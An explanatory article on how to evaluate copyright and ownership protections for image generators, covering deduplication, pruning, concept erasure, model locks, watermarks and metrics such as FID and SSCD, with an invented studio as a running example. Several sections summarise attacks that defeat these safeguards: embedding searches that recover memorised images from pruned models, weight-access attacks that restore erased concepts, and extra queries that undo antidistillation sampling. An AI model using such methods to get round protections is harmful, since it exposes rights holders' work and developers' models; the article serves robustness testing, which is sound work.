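# Evaluating protection methods for generative models by the risk each one addresses

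## What is protected, and the four kinds of protection

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of images, text or other material and produces new material of the same kind. Artists, photographers and publishers want to control what such a model does with their work, and developers want to control who uses the models they paid to build. Researchers have developed methods for both groups, but the methods do very different jobs. For example, one may reduce the copying of training images, while another proves who owns a model. In their survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that no single metric can compare such methods, and they sort the methods by the risk each one controls. To judge that argument, readers need to know what each method changes in a model and what the usual scores measure.

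### How a text-to-image model works

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, the family to which the image generator Stable Diffusion belongs. Developers train a diffusion model by damaging pictures on purpose. They take a training image, add random noise to it, and have a neural network predict the noise they added. Write $\epsilon$ for the noise, $x_t$ for the image after the noise of step $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network. Training lowers the average squared error:

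$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Models like Stable Diffusion have a billion or more of them. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and, at each of many steps, predicts the noise in the image and removes part of it.

Stable Diffusion does this work on a compressed version of the picture. The paper behind it, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), describes an encoder that shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into a picture in one pass. With an eightfold reduction, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. The aim was to reduce computation, because the strongest models that worked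 directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days to train. The decoder is also a convenient place to build in a watermark or a lock, because changing it doesn't affect the denoising process.

The user describes the picture in a prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numerical vectors, and cross-attention layers in the network use that embedding to steer each denoising step. In a common refinement called classifier-free guidance, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference.

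Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, on new data or towards a new goal, which shifts its weights slightly. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a decoder in one minute on a single GPU with fewer than 500 images. They put the cost of training Stable Diffusion from scratch at about $600,000. This difference in cost explains why most protections modify a trained model rather than start again with better data.

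A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without using noise, and computes the probabilities for each token from the tokens before it. A tester can therefore calculate how likely the model is to write out a given training passage. To detect copying by an image model, a tester instead has to measure how similar its images are to the training images.

### The data and the model

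Shi and colleagues distinguish two assets to protect. One is the data a model learned from: photographs, artworks, characters and brands. Its owner may object to the training itself, or to outputs that are too similar to the originals. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's images without permission.

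The other asset is the model, including its weights, architecture and training recipe. A thief can take the files. A competitor can also query the model repeatedly and train an imitation on its answers, without access to the weights.

The owners of these two assets can have opposing interests. Protecting a model from theft does nothing for a photographer whose pictures were used to train it, and if the photographer can prove that use, the proof is evidence against the developer. A claim that a method "protects a generative model" therefore means little unless we know whose property the method protects and from whom.

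### Reducing memorisation

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a particular training item closely. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, an almost pixel-perfect match, from template memorisation, where the model repeats only part of the item, such as the background or one object.

The simplest remedy is to find and delete duplicates and near-duplicates in the training set before training, because a model trained on the same picture many times is more likely to reproduce it. This does not protect a sensitive picture that appears only once, and it does not help a model that has already been trained unless the developer retrains it.

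Researchers have tried pruning finished models, which means setting chosen weights to zero. A method called NeMo looks for neurons in the cross-attention layers that respond unusually strongly to the prompts of memorised images, tests how much each one influences the copying, and prunes those responsible. Wanda, first built for language models, scores each weight by its size and the strength of the signal passing through it, then prunes the weights that matter most for the memorised prompts. Both methods stop most of the copying from the original prompts. But Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered most of the images from the pruned models using other inputs, and concluded that pruning conceals memorised images without removing them.

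*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) prunes the attention heads that contribute least when the image is nearly free of noise, without identifying which weights hold a given picture, and then fine-tunes the network. The smaller network has less capacity to fit individual pictures and has to rely more on what they have in common.

### Concept unlearning

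Concept unlearning changes a trained model, or how it is run, so that it no longer produces a chosen style, object or person. Kowalczuk and colleagues use the example of a car to show how this differs from tackling memorisation. Unlearning the concept "car" is meant to stop the model from drawing any cars, while tackling memorisation is meant to stop it from reproducing one particular photograph of a car and still let it draw others.

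Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced the method that most later work starts from, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD. It needs no new pictures, only the name of the concept. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes a second copy. At each training step the frozen copy makes two noise predictions, $\epsilon_c$ for the concept and $\epsilon_0$ without any prompt, and the second copy learns to output this when it receives the concept:

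$$\epsilon_0 - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0)$$

The factor $\eta$ sets the strength. The bracketed term is the direction in which the concept pulls the picture, and the minus sign reverses it. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one number in the grid without the concept and 0.5 with it. With $\eta = 1$, the new target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. A user who names the concept now gets a picture steered away from it.

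ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, which suits removing one artist's style. ESD-u changes all the other layers and acts regardless of the prompt's wording. Gandikota and colleagues used it to remove nudity, which a model can produce even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

They described the erasure as permanent, because it sits in the weights and a user cannot switch it off. They also reported that completely erasing a large concept, such as a whole class of objects, tends to damage other concepts. *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions the claim of permanence, objecting that early studies counted a concept as gone once the model no longer produced it on direct request, although other prompts could still bring it out. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*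 (2025) found ESD ineffective on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, whose architecture differs from that of version 1.4, for which ESD was built. ESD is still used as a baseline, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) compares a new erasure method against it.

### Model locks

A model lock makes a model work well only for users who hold a secret key. *ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a text prompt as the key. The owner picks a prompt, such as "with oil pastel", and an image-editing model applies it to 95% of the training pictures, which keep their correct labels. The owner leaves the other 5% unedited and gives them a wrong label. A model fine-tuned on this mixture learns to classify edited pictures correctly and unedited ones incorrectly. An authorised user therefore first runs each picture through the same editor with the same prompt. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93.94%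 to 5.72%, and editing them with the key restored it to 92.28%.

Those percentages are the share of pictures classified correctly. Shi and colleagues list ModelLock among the protections for image generators, but Gao and colleagues locked models that classify pictures or pick out the objects in them, and used the diffusion model only for editing. *PCDiff* (Gai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does lock a generator, by adding layers to the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that take a 128-bit key as input. With a wrong key, the pictures still somewhat resemble the proper ones but have artefacts and distorted colours. *GoodDiffusion* (2026) argues that a thief may find such pictures good enough, and proposes a lock that stops the model from generating anything without authorisation.

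### Proof of ownership

Watermarks and fingerprints provide evidence after the fact, when people disagree about where a picture or a model came from, but they do not prevent anything. A watermark is a deliberately placed hidden signal. A fingerprint is a distinctive behaviour, natural or implanted, by which an owner can recognise a model.

Stable Signature, by Fernandez and colleagues, builds a watermark into the decoder. They first train two networks together, one that hides a string of bits in a picture and an extractor that reads the string back, even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. They keep only the extractor and fine-tune the decoder, aiming for pictures that stay close to the original decoder's output and from which the extractor can read the owner's 48-bit signature. Because the decoder adds the signature as it produces the picture, there is no separate watermarking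 step for a user to delete, as there was in the first open release of Stable Diffusion.

To test a picture, the owner counts how many of the 48 bits the extractor reads from it match the signature. For an unmarked picture, each bit should match half the time, like a coin toss, so 41 or more will match about three times in ten million. This holds only if the extractor's output on unmarked pictures behaves like independent tosses. At first it did not, and Fernandez and colleagues had to correct the extractor. An owner can also give each customer a copy of the model with a different signature, to trace a picture to the customer whose copy made it.

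The terms differ slightly for language models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, separates text watermarks, which trace a model's output, from fingerprints, which identify the model itself. It counts watermarks in the model as fingerprints. Data owners can similarly mark their pictures before publishing them and look for the mark later, or test statistically whether a model behaves as if it had trained on their collection.

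### What the scores measure

Effectiveness is how well a protection achieves its own goal, and retained utility is how well the model still does everything else. ModelLock reports both. The fall to 5.72% measures effectiveness, and the 1.66-point drop from 93.94% to 92.28% is the utility that an authorised user loses. Robustness is whether the protection holds when someone works against it, and testing it requires a separate experiment with an attacker. The experimenter has to state a threat model, which specifies who attacks, what they can access and how much effort they can make. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the protection.

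Shi and colleagues call measures of picture quality, speed and memory use auxiliary, because they show what a protection costs and not whether it works. The most common of them is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It compares two sets of pictures. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every picture into a list of features, and the score combines the gap between the two sets' average features ($m_1$, $m_2$) with the gap between their covariances ($C_1$, $C_2$), which describe how the features vary together:

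$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means the two sets of pictures are more alike, and Heusel and colleagues showed that the score rises steadily with added noise, blur or black rectangles. One version of PCDiff scored 8.5 with the right key and 36.3 with a wrong one, both against pictures from the unprotected model. Scores measured against a different reference set are not comparable with these two. FID also cannot reveal copying, since a model that reproduced its reference pictures exactly would get a perfect score of zero.

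The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions, turns the picture and the text into vectors, and the score reflects how closely the vectors align. A picture of a cat on a windowsill should score higher with "a cat looking out of a window" than with "a red car". After unlearning, testers want this score to stay high for prompts unrelated to the removed content.

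The SSCD score compares two pictures, using a network trained to detect copies. Kowalczuk and colleagues found an average score of 0.90 between training images and the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from memorised prompts, against 0.17 for prompts it had not memorised. They treat any score above 0.7 as a copy. Their memorisation rate is the share of known memorised images for which at least one of ten tries scores above 0.7.

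For watermarks and other detectors, the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the test flags. A detection rate can't be interpreted without it, so papers report the true positive rate, the share of real cases caught, at a fixed false positive rate. Fernandez and colleagues cite a detector that works without a watermark and catches half of all generated pictures at a false positive rate of about one in a hundred. On a platform that receives a billion pictures a day, it would wrongly flag about ten million. Stable Signature detected 99% of unmodified pictures at a false positive rate of one in a billion.

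The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack defeats the protection, and what counts as defeat depends on the protection's goal. In a paper on unlearning, a rate of 20% may mean that the erased style came back in 20 of 100 attempts. In a paper on watermarks, it may mean that the attacker removed the mark from 20 of 100 pictures and left them looking good.

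## Writing down the claim before choosing a metric

The scores described above measure different things, so a tester has to know what a protection should achieve before choosing among them. An invented example will run through the following sections. A studio trains an image generator and publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model. It produces proper pictures only with a key, which the studio sells. The studio makes five claims:

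1. The model does not reproduce 200 named paintings from its training data.
2. The model no longer imitates the style of one painter, who asked the studio to remove it.
3. A stolen copy, meaning one that somebody runs without buying the key, is useless.
4. The studio can prove that a copy of the model is its own.
5. Another painter, whose pictures are in the training data, can show that the studio used them.

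Nobody could test these claims as they stand. The word "useless" sets no threshold, and the promise about the 200 paintings leaves open who is trying to extract them and how hard they try. A testable claim needs seven fields:

- the asset, which is the data or the model that the method protects
- the risk variable, the quantity that the method should change
- the failure event, an observation that counts as one failure
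- the attacker's access and budget
- the control, against which the tester compares the protected model
- the permitted loss of utility
- the costlier error, which is either missing a real failure or raising a false alarm

The tester should fill in all seven before running anything, since it is tempting to choose a threshold that finished results already meet. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives similar advice for AI systems in general and rejects a single accuracy threshold for all of them. How much evidence a claim needs depends on how severe the errors are, whom they affect and whether anyone can reverse them.

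### Risk variable and failure event

For the painter's style, the risk variable could be what the model has learned or what it produces. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call the corresponding goals removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, most directly by training a new model without that data. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, but the information may stay in the weights.

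Success at one does not guarantee the other. The image model CommonCanvas was trained on personal photographs in which Mickey Mouse appeared, but on no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, and it could still generate him on request. So if the painter wants her pictures deleted, testing the model's outputs cannot show that the studio complied. If she wants the imitations to stop, deleting her pictures may not be enough.

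The failure event turns the risk variable into something a tester can count. For the 200 paintings, the studio could count a copy whenever a generated picture has an SSCD score above 0.7 against the original, the cut-off that Kowalczuk and colleagues used. It cannot count copyright infringements this way, because US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in their expression, and Bogen and colleagues point out that no measure of similarity lets a program decide that. The studio should therefore limit its promise to similarity scores and leave infringement to the courts.

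### Attacker, control, cost and error

The threat model goes in the attacker field. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on models that predict how an environment will change, asks evaluators to state the attacker's access, budget, and knowledge of the system and its defences.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that once a model's weights are published, users can switch off any filter outside the model and fine-tune the model to undo safeguards inside it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data defeats any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the work burdensome. The studio therefore can't claim that nobody will ever bring the painter's style back, only that nobody will do so with, for example, 20 of her pictures and one day on one GPU.

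The control shows what would have happened without the protection. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests a method that reduces memorisation while the model is running. The researchers started from 500 prompts that earlier work had linked to memorised pictures and kept only those for which the unprotected model scored above 0.7, which left 215 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Had they kept all 500, a protection that did nothing would have appeared to prevent copying for 285 of them (57%), because the unprotected model gave no copy for those prompts. They also ran one component of the method on 200 prompts that the model had not memorised and found no significant change in picture quality.

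Most protections have a strength setting, and a stronger setting usually lowers quality more, so a single method can produce a range of scores. The same researchers compared methods with each tuned for the least copying, and again with each tuned for the best match between picture and prompt. If the studio states in advance how much quality it will give up, it can't use the strong setting for the copying test and the mild one for the quality test.

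How much testing is enough depends on which error would do more harm. If the studio wrongly declares a painting safe, it cannot recall the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. The company reverted an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found problems, but it has no reliable way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. The studio therefore needs to attempt extraction many times. If 100 attempts produce no copy, the true rate could still be 3%, because a model that copies 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing no copy in 100 independent attempts ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). After 1,000 attempts without a copy, the corresponding rate is 0.3%.

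Proof of ownership is different because a false positive can mean accusing an innocent developer. The studio should first set a very low false positive rate and accept that it will miss some copies.

### The survey's classification

Shi and colleagues sort protections by risk variable, which helps with choosing metrics. The first class, information exposure control, covers what protected material a model can take in or reveal. The second, generative behaviour constraint, covers what the model produces and how others can use its abilities. The third, attribution and accountability, covers whether someone can prove ownership or misuse afterwards. They divide each class into data and model protections, and list separate metrics for effectiveness and robustness.

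| Class | Asset | Typical methods | Effectiveness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure control | Data | Removing duplicates, training on corrupted pictures, perturbing pictures | SSCD score, pixel distance, share of duplicates removed | Protection left after compression, added noise or purification |
| Information exposure control | Model | Model locks | Quality with and without the key | How often attackers unlock the model, recover the key or get round it by fine-tuning |
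| Generative behaviour constraint | Data | Prompt filters, concept unlearning, guidance while the model runs | How often the concept is gone, how well other concepts survive | How often an attack brings the concept back |
| Generative behaviour constraint | Model | Defences against imitation through queries and against unauthorised fine-tuning | How closely the imitation matches the original, how well fine-tuned pictures match a person | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
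| Attribution and accountability | Data | Tests for use of a dataset, data watermarks | True positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, watermark bits recovered | Detection after edits or attempts at removal |
| Attribution and accountability | Model | Tracing a picture to its model, fingerprints, model watermarks | Share of pictures traced correctly, watermark bits recovered, true positive rate | Detection after image edits, fine-tuning or pruning |

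To perturb a picture is to change it so slightly that people barely notice, while a model that trains on it learns badly.

An earlier paper, *U Can't Gen This?* (2024), classified protections for training data by mode, granularity and the phase in which they are applied. Shi and colleagues object to sorting by phase because it groups together methods with unrelated aims. During training, for instance, one developer may try to reduce what the model retains, while another may insert a watermark that the model should retain.

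Shi and colleagues distinguish primary metrics, which measure whether a protection works against its own risk, from auxiliary ones. The same metric can be either, depending on the protection. FID is auxiliary for a watermark, where it measures whether marking has degraded the images. It is primary for a lock, because the difference in FID between images generated with and without the key measures how well the lock works.

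The claim can even determine whether a high or low score is better. In *COPYRIGHTMETER*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested perturbation methods by fine-tuning a model on protected pictures and seeing how well it imitated them. They wanted a low FID between the protected pictures and the originals, since an artist's work should still look right, but a high FID between the imitations and the originals. A method called Mist raised the second FID from about 150 to 400, which counted as a success.

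The classification doesn't settle where every method belongs. Shi and colleagues place each one by its primary objective and accept that some methods overlap. They call defences against unauthorised personalisation, in which someone fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a person or style, "inherently cross-cutting". They file these defences under model protection because the attacker reuses the model's abilities. But one of them, Anti-DreamBooth, works by perturbing the pictures that people share. Glaze, which artists use against style imitation, also perturbs shared pictures, but the survey lists it under data exposure.

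The survey divides memorisation methods in a similar way, placing deduplication under exposure control and NeMo's pruning under behaviour constraint. It lists the SSCD score for the exposure class and a separate "memorization score" for the behaviour class. Testers who took their metrics straight from the table could measure deduplication and NeMo differently, although both should stop a model from copying its training images. Writing the claim first avoids this, because the two methods would share a risk variable and a failure event.

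### The studio's five claims

The table fills in the seven fields for the invented studio. All of its numbers are invented too, apart from the SSCD cut-off.

| Field | The 200 paintings | The painter's style | The lock | Ownership | Use of a painter's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Paintings (data) | Style (data) | The model | The model | Her 300 pictures (data) |
| Risk variable | How often the model reproduces them | How often the model produces the style | Quality of pictures made without the key | How reliably the studio recognises its own model | How reliably she recognises a model that trained on her pictures |
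| Failure event | A picture scores above 0.7 on SSCD against a painting | A style classifier names the painter | FID without the key is at most 10 points worse than with it | The test misses a copy or flags another developer's model | The test misses a model that used her pictures or flags one that did not |
| Attacker's access and budget | The weights, one GPU for a day | The weights, 20 of her pictures, one GPU for a day | The weights but no key, $2,000 of computing | The weights, any fine-tuning or editing that leaves the pictures usable | Control of training, including editing her pictures first and fine-tuning afterwards |
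| Control | The model before protection | The model before unlearning | The model with the key | 1,000 models by other developers | Models trained without her pictures |
| Permitted loss of utility | CLIP score on unrelated prompts falls by at most 2% | The classifier recognises other styles at most 3 points less often | FID with the key rises by at most 1 point over the unlocked model | FID rises by at most 1 point | No change to her pictures that buyers notice |
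| Costlier error | Missing a copy | Missing a return of the style | Missing a way round the lock | Accusing an innocent developer | Accusing an innocent developer |

In the last column, the attacker is a developer, possibly the studio itself, who wants to hide the use of the pictures. The choice of test also depends on the painter's access. She can download this model and examine its weights, but if the studio ran it behind a website, she would see only its outputs.

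### When one field is wrong

Suppose the studio had written "prompts only" as the attacker's access for the style claim. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) show how much that restriction could miss. They tried to remove ten everyday concepts, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE (which edits the cross-attention layers directly) and Receler (which adds training against hostile prompts). They then used an object detector to count how many generated pictures still contained the concept.

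With ordinary prompts, the unprotected model showed the concept in 96.1% of its pictures. The share fell to 26.5% with ESD, 18.5% with UCE and 15.0% with Receler. When an attacker could also use the altered model's weights, the shares rose to 91.1%, 90.4% and 56.0%, respectively.

Weng and colleagues call access to the weights "rarely realistic". That may be fair for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but everyone who downloads the studio's model has this access. A reported 15% would accurately measure an attacker the studio does not face, and the painter could not rely on it.

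The access field also determines which remedies count. Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, which finds the part of a half-finished picture where the concept is forming and replaces it with fresh noise. In one of their hardest tests with access to the weights, it cut the share for ESD from 92.9% to 35.1%. But whoever runs the model has to perform this extra step, and a user with a downloaded copy can skip it. *You Don't Need All That Attention* acknowledges the same limitation for every method against memorisation that acts only while the model runs, since the memorised pictures stay in the weights.

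An unrealistic attacker budget can be just as misleading. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) examines antidistillation sampling, a protection for language models. In distillation, a competitor trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. Antidistillation sampling shifts the teacher's choice of words towards those that should harm the student, but this also lowers the teacher's accuracy. In the original evaluation, the attacker asked each of 5,231 maths questions once. The student lost about 40% of its accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy dropped by 20%.

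Libon and colleagues used the same questions but allowed more queries. They also let the attacker clean up the answers, which requires nothing from the provider. With two queries per question, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the milder settings of the protection. Changing only the number of queries per question reduced the measured loss from 40% to a few percent.

Libon and colleagues found no particular reason for the original limit of one query per question. A legitimate user who gets a wrong answer will ask again, so they argue that an attacker should get at least as many tries. If users need 1.5 tries on average to get a correct answer, an attacker with 5,231 questions should get about 7,850 queries. A protection that causes more wrong answers therefore has to withstand more queries.

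They also advise setting the budget by the cost of the attacker's next-best alternative. The $2,000 in the studio's lock claim follows that advice, since a thief in this example would pay roughly that much to fine-tune a free public model to the same quality. A thief has no reason to spend more than that on breaking the lock, and a test that allowed only $50 would make the lock look stronger than it is. Libon and colleagues recommend reporting results for several attackers instead of one, so the studio could test at $50, $500 and $2,000 and publish all three results.

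## Testing whether a model still reproduces its training data

The studio first claims that its model does not reproduce 200 named paintings. The test is to prompt the model for each painting many times and count the copies. The count depends on the prompts, the number of pictures per prompt, the similarity score and the cut-off, so the studio has to fix all four in advance and publish them with the result. It also has to run the same test on pictures the model has not memorised, to see how often the test reports a copy by mistake.

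### The procedure

The test needs items that the unprotected model copies, and few lists of them exist. Most research on image models uses the same 500 prompts from LAION, the web-scraped collection of captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4. The studio would have to make its own list by prompting the unprotected model with each painting's title and caption and keeping the paintings it copies. If it copies 60 of the 200, only those 60 can show how well the protection works, although the studio still has to check the other 140 before it makes its promise.

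The tester then fixes the number of generations per prompt. Each generation starts from different random noise, set by a number called the seed, so one prompt yields many different pictures. Kowalczuk and colleagues used ten seeds. Because one copy among the ten is enough to count an image as memorised, the memorisation rate depends on the number of tries. Suppose a protection lowers the chance of a copy to 5% per generation for every item on the list. The same model would then get a memorisation rate of about $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, with ten tries per item and 99% with 100 tries.

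Besides the unprotected model, the test needs a second control made up of pictures that the model has not memorised. These are used to measure the false alarm rate, which matters most when the tester searches hard for a copy.

### Pixel distance, SSCD and partial copies

The simplest way to compare two pictures is to subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel, and average the squared differences. This takes little compute, but the average is large for a copy that the model has cropped, mirrored or shifted sideways by a few pixels, and it can be small for two unrelated pictures with plain white backgrounds. The structural similarity index (SSIM) also works on pixels but compares brightness, contrast and structure, and MS-SSIM does so at several scales.

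Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared SSIM, MS-SSIM and SSCD on 1,500 pictures generated from 300 of the memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had labelled each picture by hand as a verbatim copy, a template copy (which repeats only part of a training image) or not memorised.

| Test | SSIM | MS-SSIM | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
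| Verbatim copies caught at a 1% false positive rate | 89.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Template copies caught at a 1% false positive rate | 30.0% | 85.6% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy in telling template copies from pictures not memorised, at preset cut-offs | 77.9% | 65.1% | 66.1% |

SSCD ranked nearly all the template copies above the unrelated pictures, yet it was right only two times in three when Di and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.5 taken from earlier work. If many template copies score below 0.5 but still well above unrelated pictures, the problem is largely the cut-off. A tester can avoid it by scoring a few hundred pictures that the model has not memorised and setting the cut-off at the score that only 1% of them exceed.

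The scores also depend on which training images each generated picture is compared with. Di and colleagues compared each one with all 498 training images they could obtain from the list and kept the best match. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared it only with the image that belonged to the prompt. Their average score was 0.18 for template prompts and 0.17 for prompts the model had not memorised, so no cut-off could separate the two groups well. One prompt can reproduce parts of many training images. When Di and colleagues made 20 pictures per prompt, some prompts matched as many as 17 different images. For example, several prompts named carpets by the same company, and a request for one carpet could return the stock picture of another.

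A third weakness is that SSCD gives one score for the whole picture. If a model redraws a protected character exactly but places it in a new landscape, the landscape lowers the score. FB-Mem, a method by Di and colleagues, therefore compares the foregrounds and backgrounds of the two pictures separately. It labels a picture as a verbatim copy, a foreground copy, a background copy or not memorised. Di and colleagues built it on MS-SSIM, partly because SSCD can miss a near-identical picture that differs in one small region, and partly for speed. Comparing one picture with 500 training images took 24 seconds with MS-SSIM and over five minutes with SSCD.

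Scoring the foreground separately changes the results. For the 388 template images on the list of 500, Kowalczuk and colleagues found a memorisation rate of 0.07 in the unprotected model when they scored whole pictures, and 0.14 when they scored the foreground alone. Di and colleagues found that pruning and similar changes to the weights left partial copies, especially in the foreground. The choice of score may matter less when the aim is only to rank protections. *You Don't Need All That Attention* scored template copying with both SSCD and DINO, a general-purpose image network, and reached consistent conclusions about which methods worked.

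### Pruned models that still hold the pictures

Kowalczuk and colleagues used this procedure to test the two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the list of 500 prompts, but their main results cover only the 112 images that the model copies verbatim. They first ran each pruned model on the original prompts. They then used the weights to search for text embeddings that would make the model reproduce a particular image, and ran the model on those.

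| Model and input | Average SSCD score | Memorisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, original prompts | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| NeMo, original prompts | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| NeMo, searched embeddings | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Wanda, original prompts | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Wanda, searched embeddings | 0.76 | 0.72 |

With Wanda applied, the model reproduced none of the 112 images from their original prompts in ten tries each, but it reproduced about 81 of them from embeddings found by search.

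Such a search could create copies as well as find them. The embedding contains 59,136 numbers, while the latent of a finished picture has only 16,384, so a long enough search might store the picture in the embedding. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked this with 100 photographs that the model had not memorised. After 1,000 search steps, the model reproduced all of them with scores above 0.7. A tester who searched that long without a control would wrongly count such pictures as memorised.

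They therefore limited the search to 50 steps and measured how the memorisation rate rose with effort, both for memorised images and for the control:

| Search steps | NeMo | Wanda | Images not memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The evidence against NeMo is overwhelming from the first step. For Wanda, the summary table gives 0.72 at 50 steps, against 0.00 for the control, and that gap is also too wide for false alarms to explain. The 0.91 at 150 steps is harder to interpret because a quarter of the control images were also reproduced.

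The search needs the weights and a copy of the training image to use as its target, so anyone who can run it already has the image. The result shows that the pruned weights still contain the image in some recoverable form, which matters to an owner who asked for deletion. Pruning did much better against people who only type prompts. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried an existing attack that searches for ordinary text prompts, and it recovered no memorised images from the pruned models. They describe pruning as a useful first layer of protection.

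This makes the studio's first claim ambiguous, because the studio specified that the attacker has the weights but not whether the attacker also has the paintings. If the paintings are on public display, the studio should assume the attacker has them, and pruning would then fail the test.

Pruning 10% of the weights in the affected layers with Wanda, instead of 1%, reduced the rate under search to 0.01, but image quality worsened, with FID rising from 16.86 to 37.34. Kowalczuk and colleagues also applied NeMo five times, searching for new embeddings after each round, but the rate stayed at 0.99. They think the methods fail because a memorized image is not stored in a few identifiable weights. When they searched for one image from 100 random starting points, all 100 attempts succeeded, and the pruning methods selected different weights for different successful embeddings.

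Methods for removing concepts did no better. ESD cut the memorisation rate on the original prompts to 0.11, but the rate under search was 0.98. For Concept Ablation, a similar method, the rates were 0.29 and 0.97. Kowalczuk and colleagues had trained both for at least ten times as long as their designers did. They suspect such methods fail because the methods work from a single prompt, or paraphrases of it, while many other inputs lead to the same image. SISS, a method for removing individual images, left 39% of them recoverable.

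### A repair that changes all the weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose fine-tuning the whole model. For each memorised image, they first make substitutes with similar content but different details. They then search for embeddings that bring the original back, and train the model to produce the substitutes from those embeddings. They also train on ordinary captioned pictures to preserve the model's other abilities. After five passes through the memorised images, the reproduction rate was 0.00 on the original prompts. It was 0.02 when they searched for embeddings, the same as for images the model had never memorised. FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61.

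For template images, the foreground was scored separately. Under search, the foreground memorisation rate was 0.07 for the fine-tuned model, 0.35 for NeMo and 0.24 for Wanda. The control's rate was also 0.07, so the fine-tuned model showed no detectable partial copying beyond the test's false-alarm rate.

The model was trained against the same kind of search that later tested it, so a different search might recover more. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested one other way to recover images, further fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, after which the rate was 0.03. The method also takes more computing than pruning, and the developer must know which images the model has memorised.

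The evidence is also limited to two models from 2022, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. For version 2.0, Kowalczuk and colleagues could confirm only 32 memorised images. Under search, the rates for those images were 1.00 with NeMo, 0.53 with Wanda and 0.06 with their own method. Developers have since removed more duplicates from their training data, which reduces memorisation, and nobody has published a comparable list of memorised prompts for a newer model. The test therefore gives no estimate of how much a current image generator has memorised.

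Work on newer models sometimes uses the word "memorisation" for something other than reproducing training images. In *Unconsciously Forget*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pruned the image generator FLUX to reduce what they call memorisation of copyrighted content, then asked other AI models whether the pictures still showed features of a named character, film or celebrity. This tests whether a concept has been removed, since a new drawing of a superhero would count as a failure even if it resembled no training image. The results also depended heavily on which model judged the pictures. For comic characters drawn by an unmodified version of FLUX, GPT-4o found such features in 42.6% of pictures and LLaVA, an open model, in 90.5%.

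### How many clean generations are enough

As the earlier example showed, 100 attempts without a copy still leave room for a true rate of 3%. For any number $n$ of clean pictures from one prompt, the same reasoning sets an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the chance $p$ of a copy per generation:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If ten generations contain no copies, the upper limit on the copying rate, $p_{\max}$, is 26%. A protected model that copies a painting once in every four or five requests would still have more than a 5% chance of passing a ten-seed test. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 generations without a copy.

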